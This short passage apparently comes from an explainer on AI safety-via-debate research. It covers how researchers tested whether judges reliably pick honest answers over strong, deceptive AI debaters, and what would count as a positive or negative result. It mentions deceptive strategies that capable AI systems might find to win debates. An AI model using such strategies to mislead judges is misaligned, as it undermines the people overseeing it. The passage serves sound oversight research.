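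Michael and colleagues warn against weakening dishonest debaters by using only AI systems already trained to be helpful and honest. Honest debaters would then never learn to answer the deceptive strategies that more capable systems might find later. Ought also wanted judges to choose the honest answer consistently even when the malicious expert was very strong or had many advantages.

For Barnes and colleagues, a result was positive if the rules worked reliably on the hardest questions and against the most devious strategies they could find. A single question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won would have been enough for a negative result. Even after a positive result, they might have been uncertain whether the rules would hold for debaters more skilled than any person.
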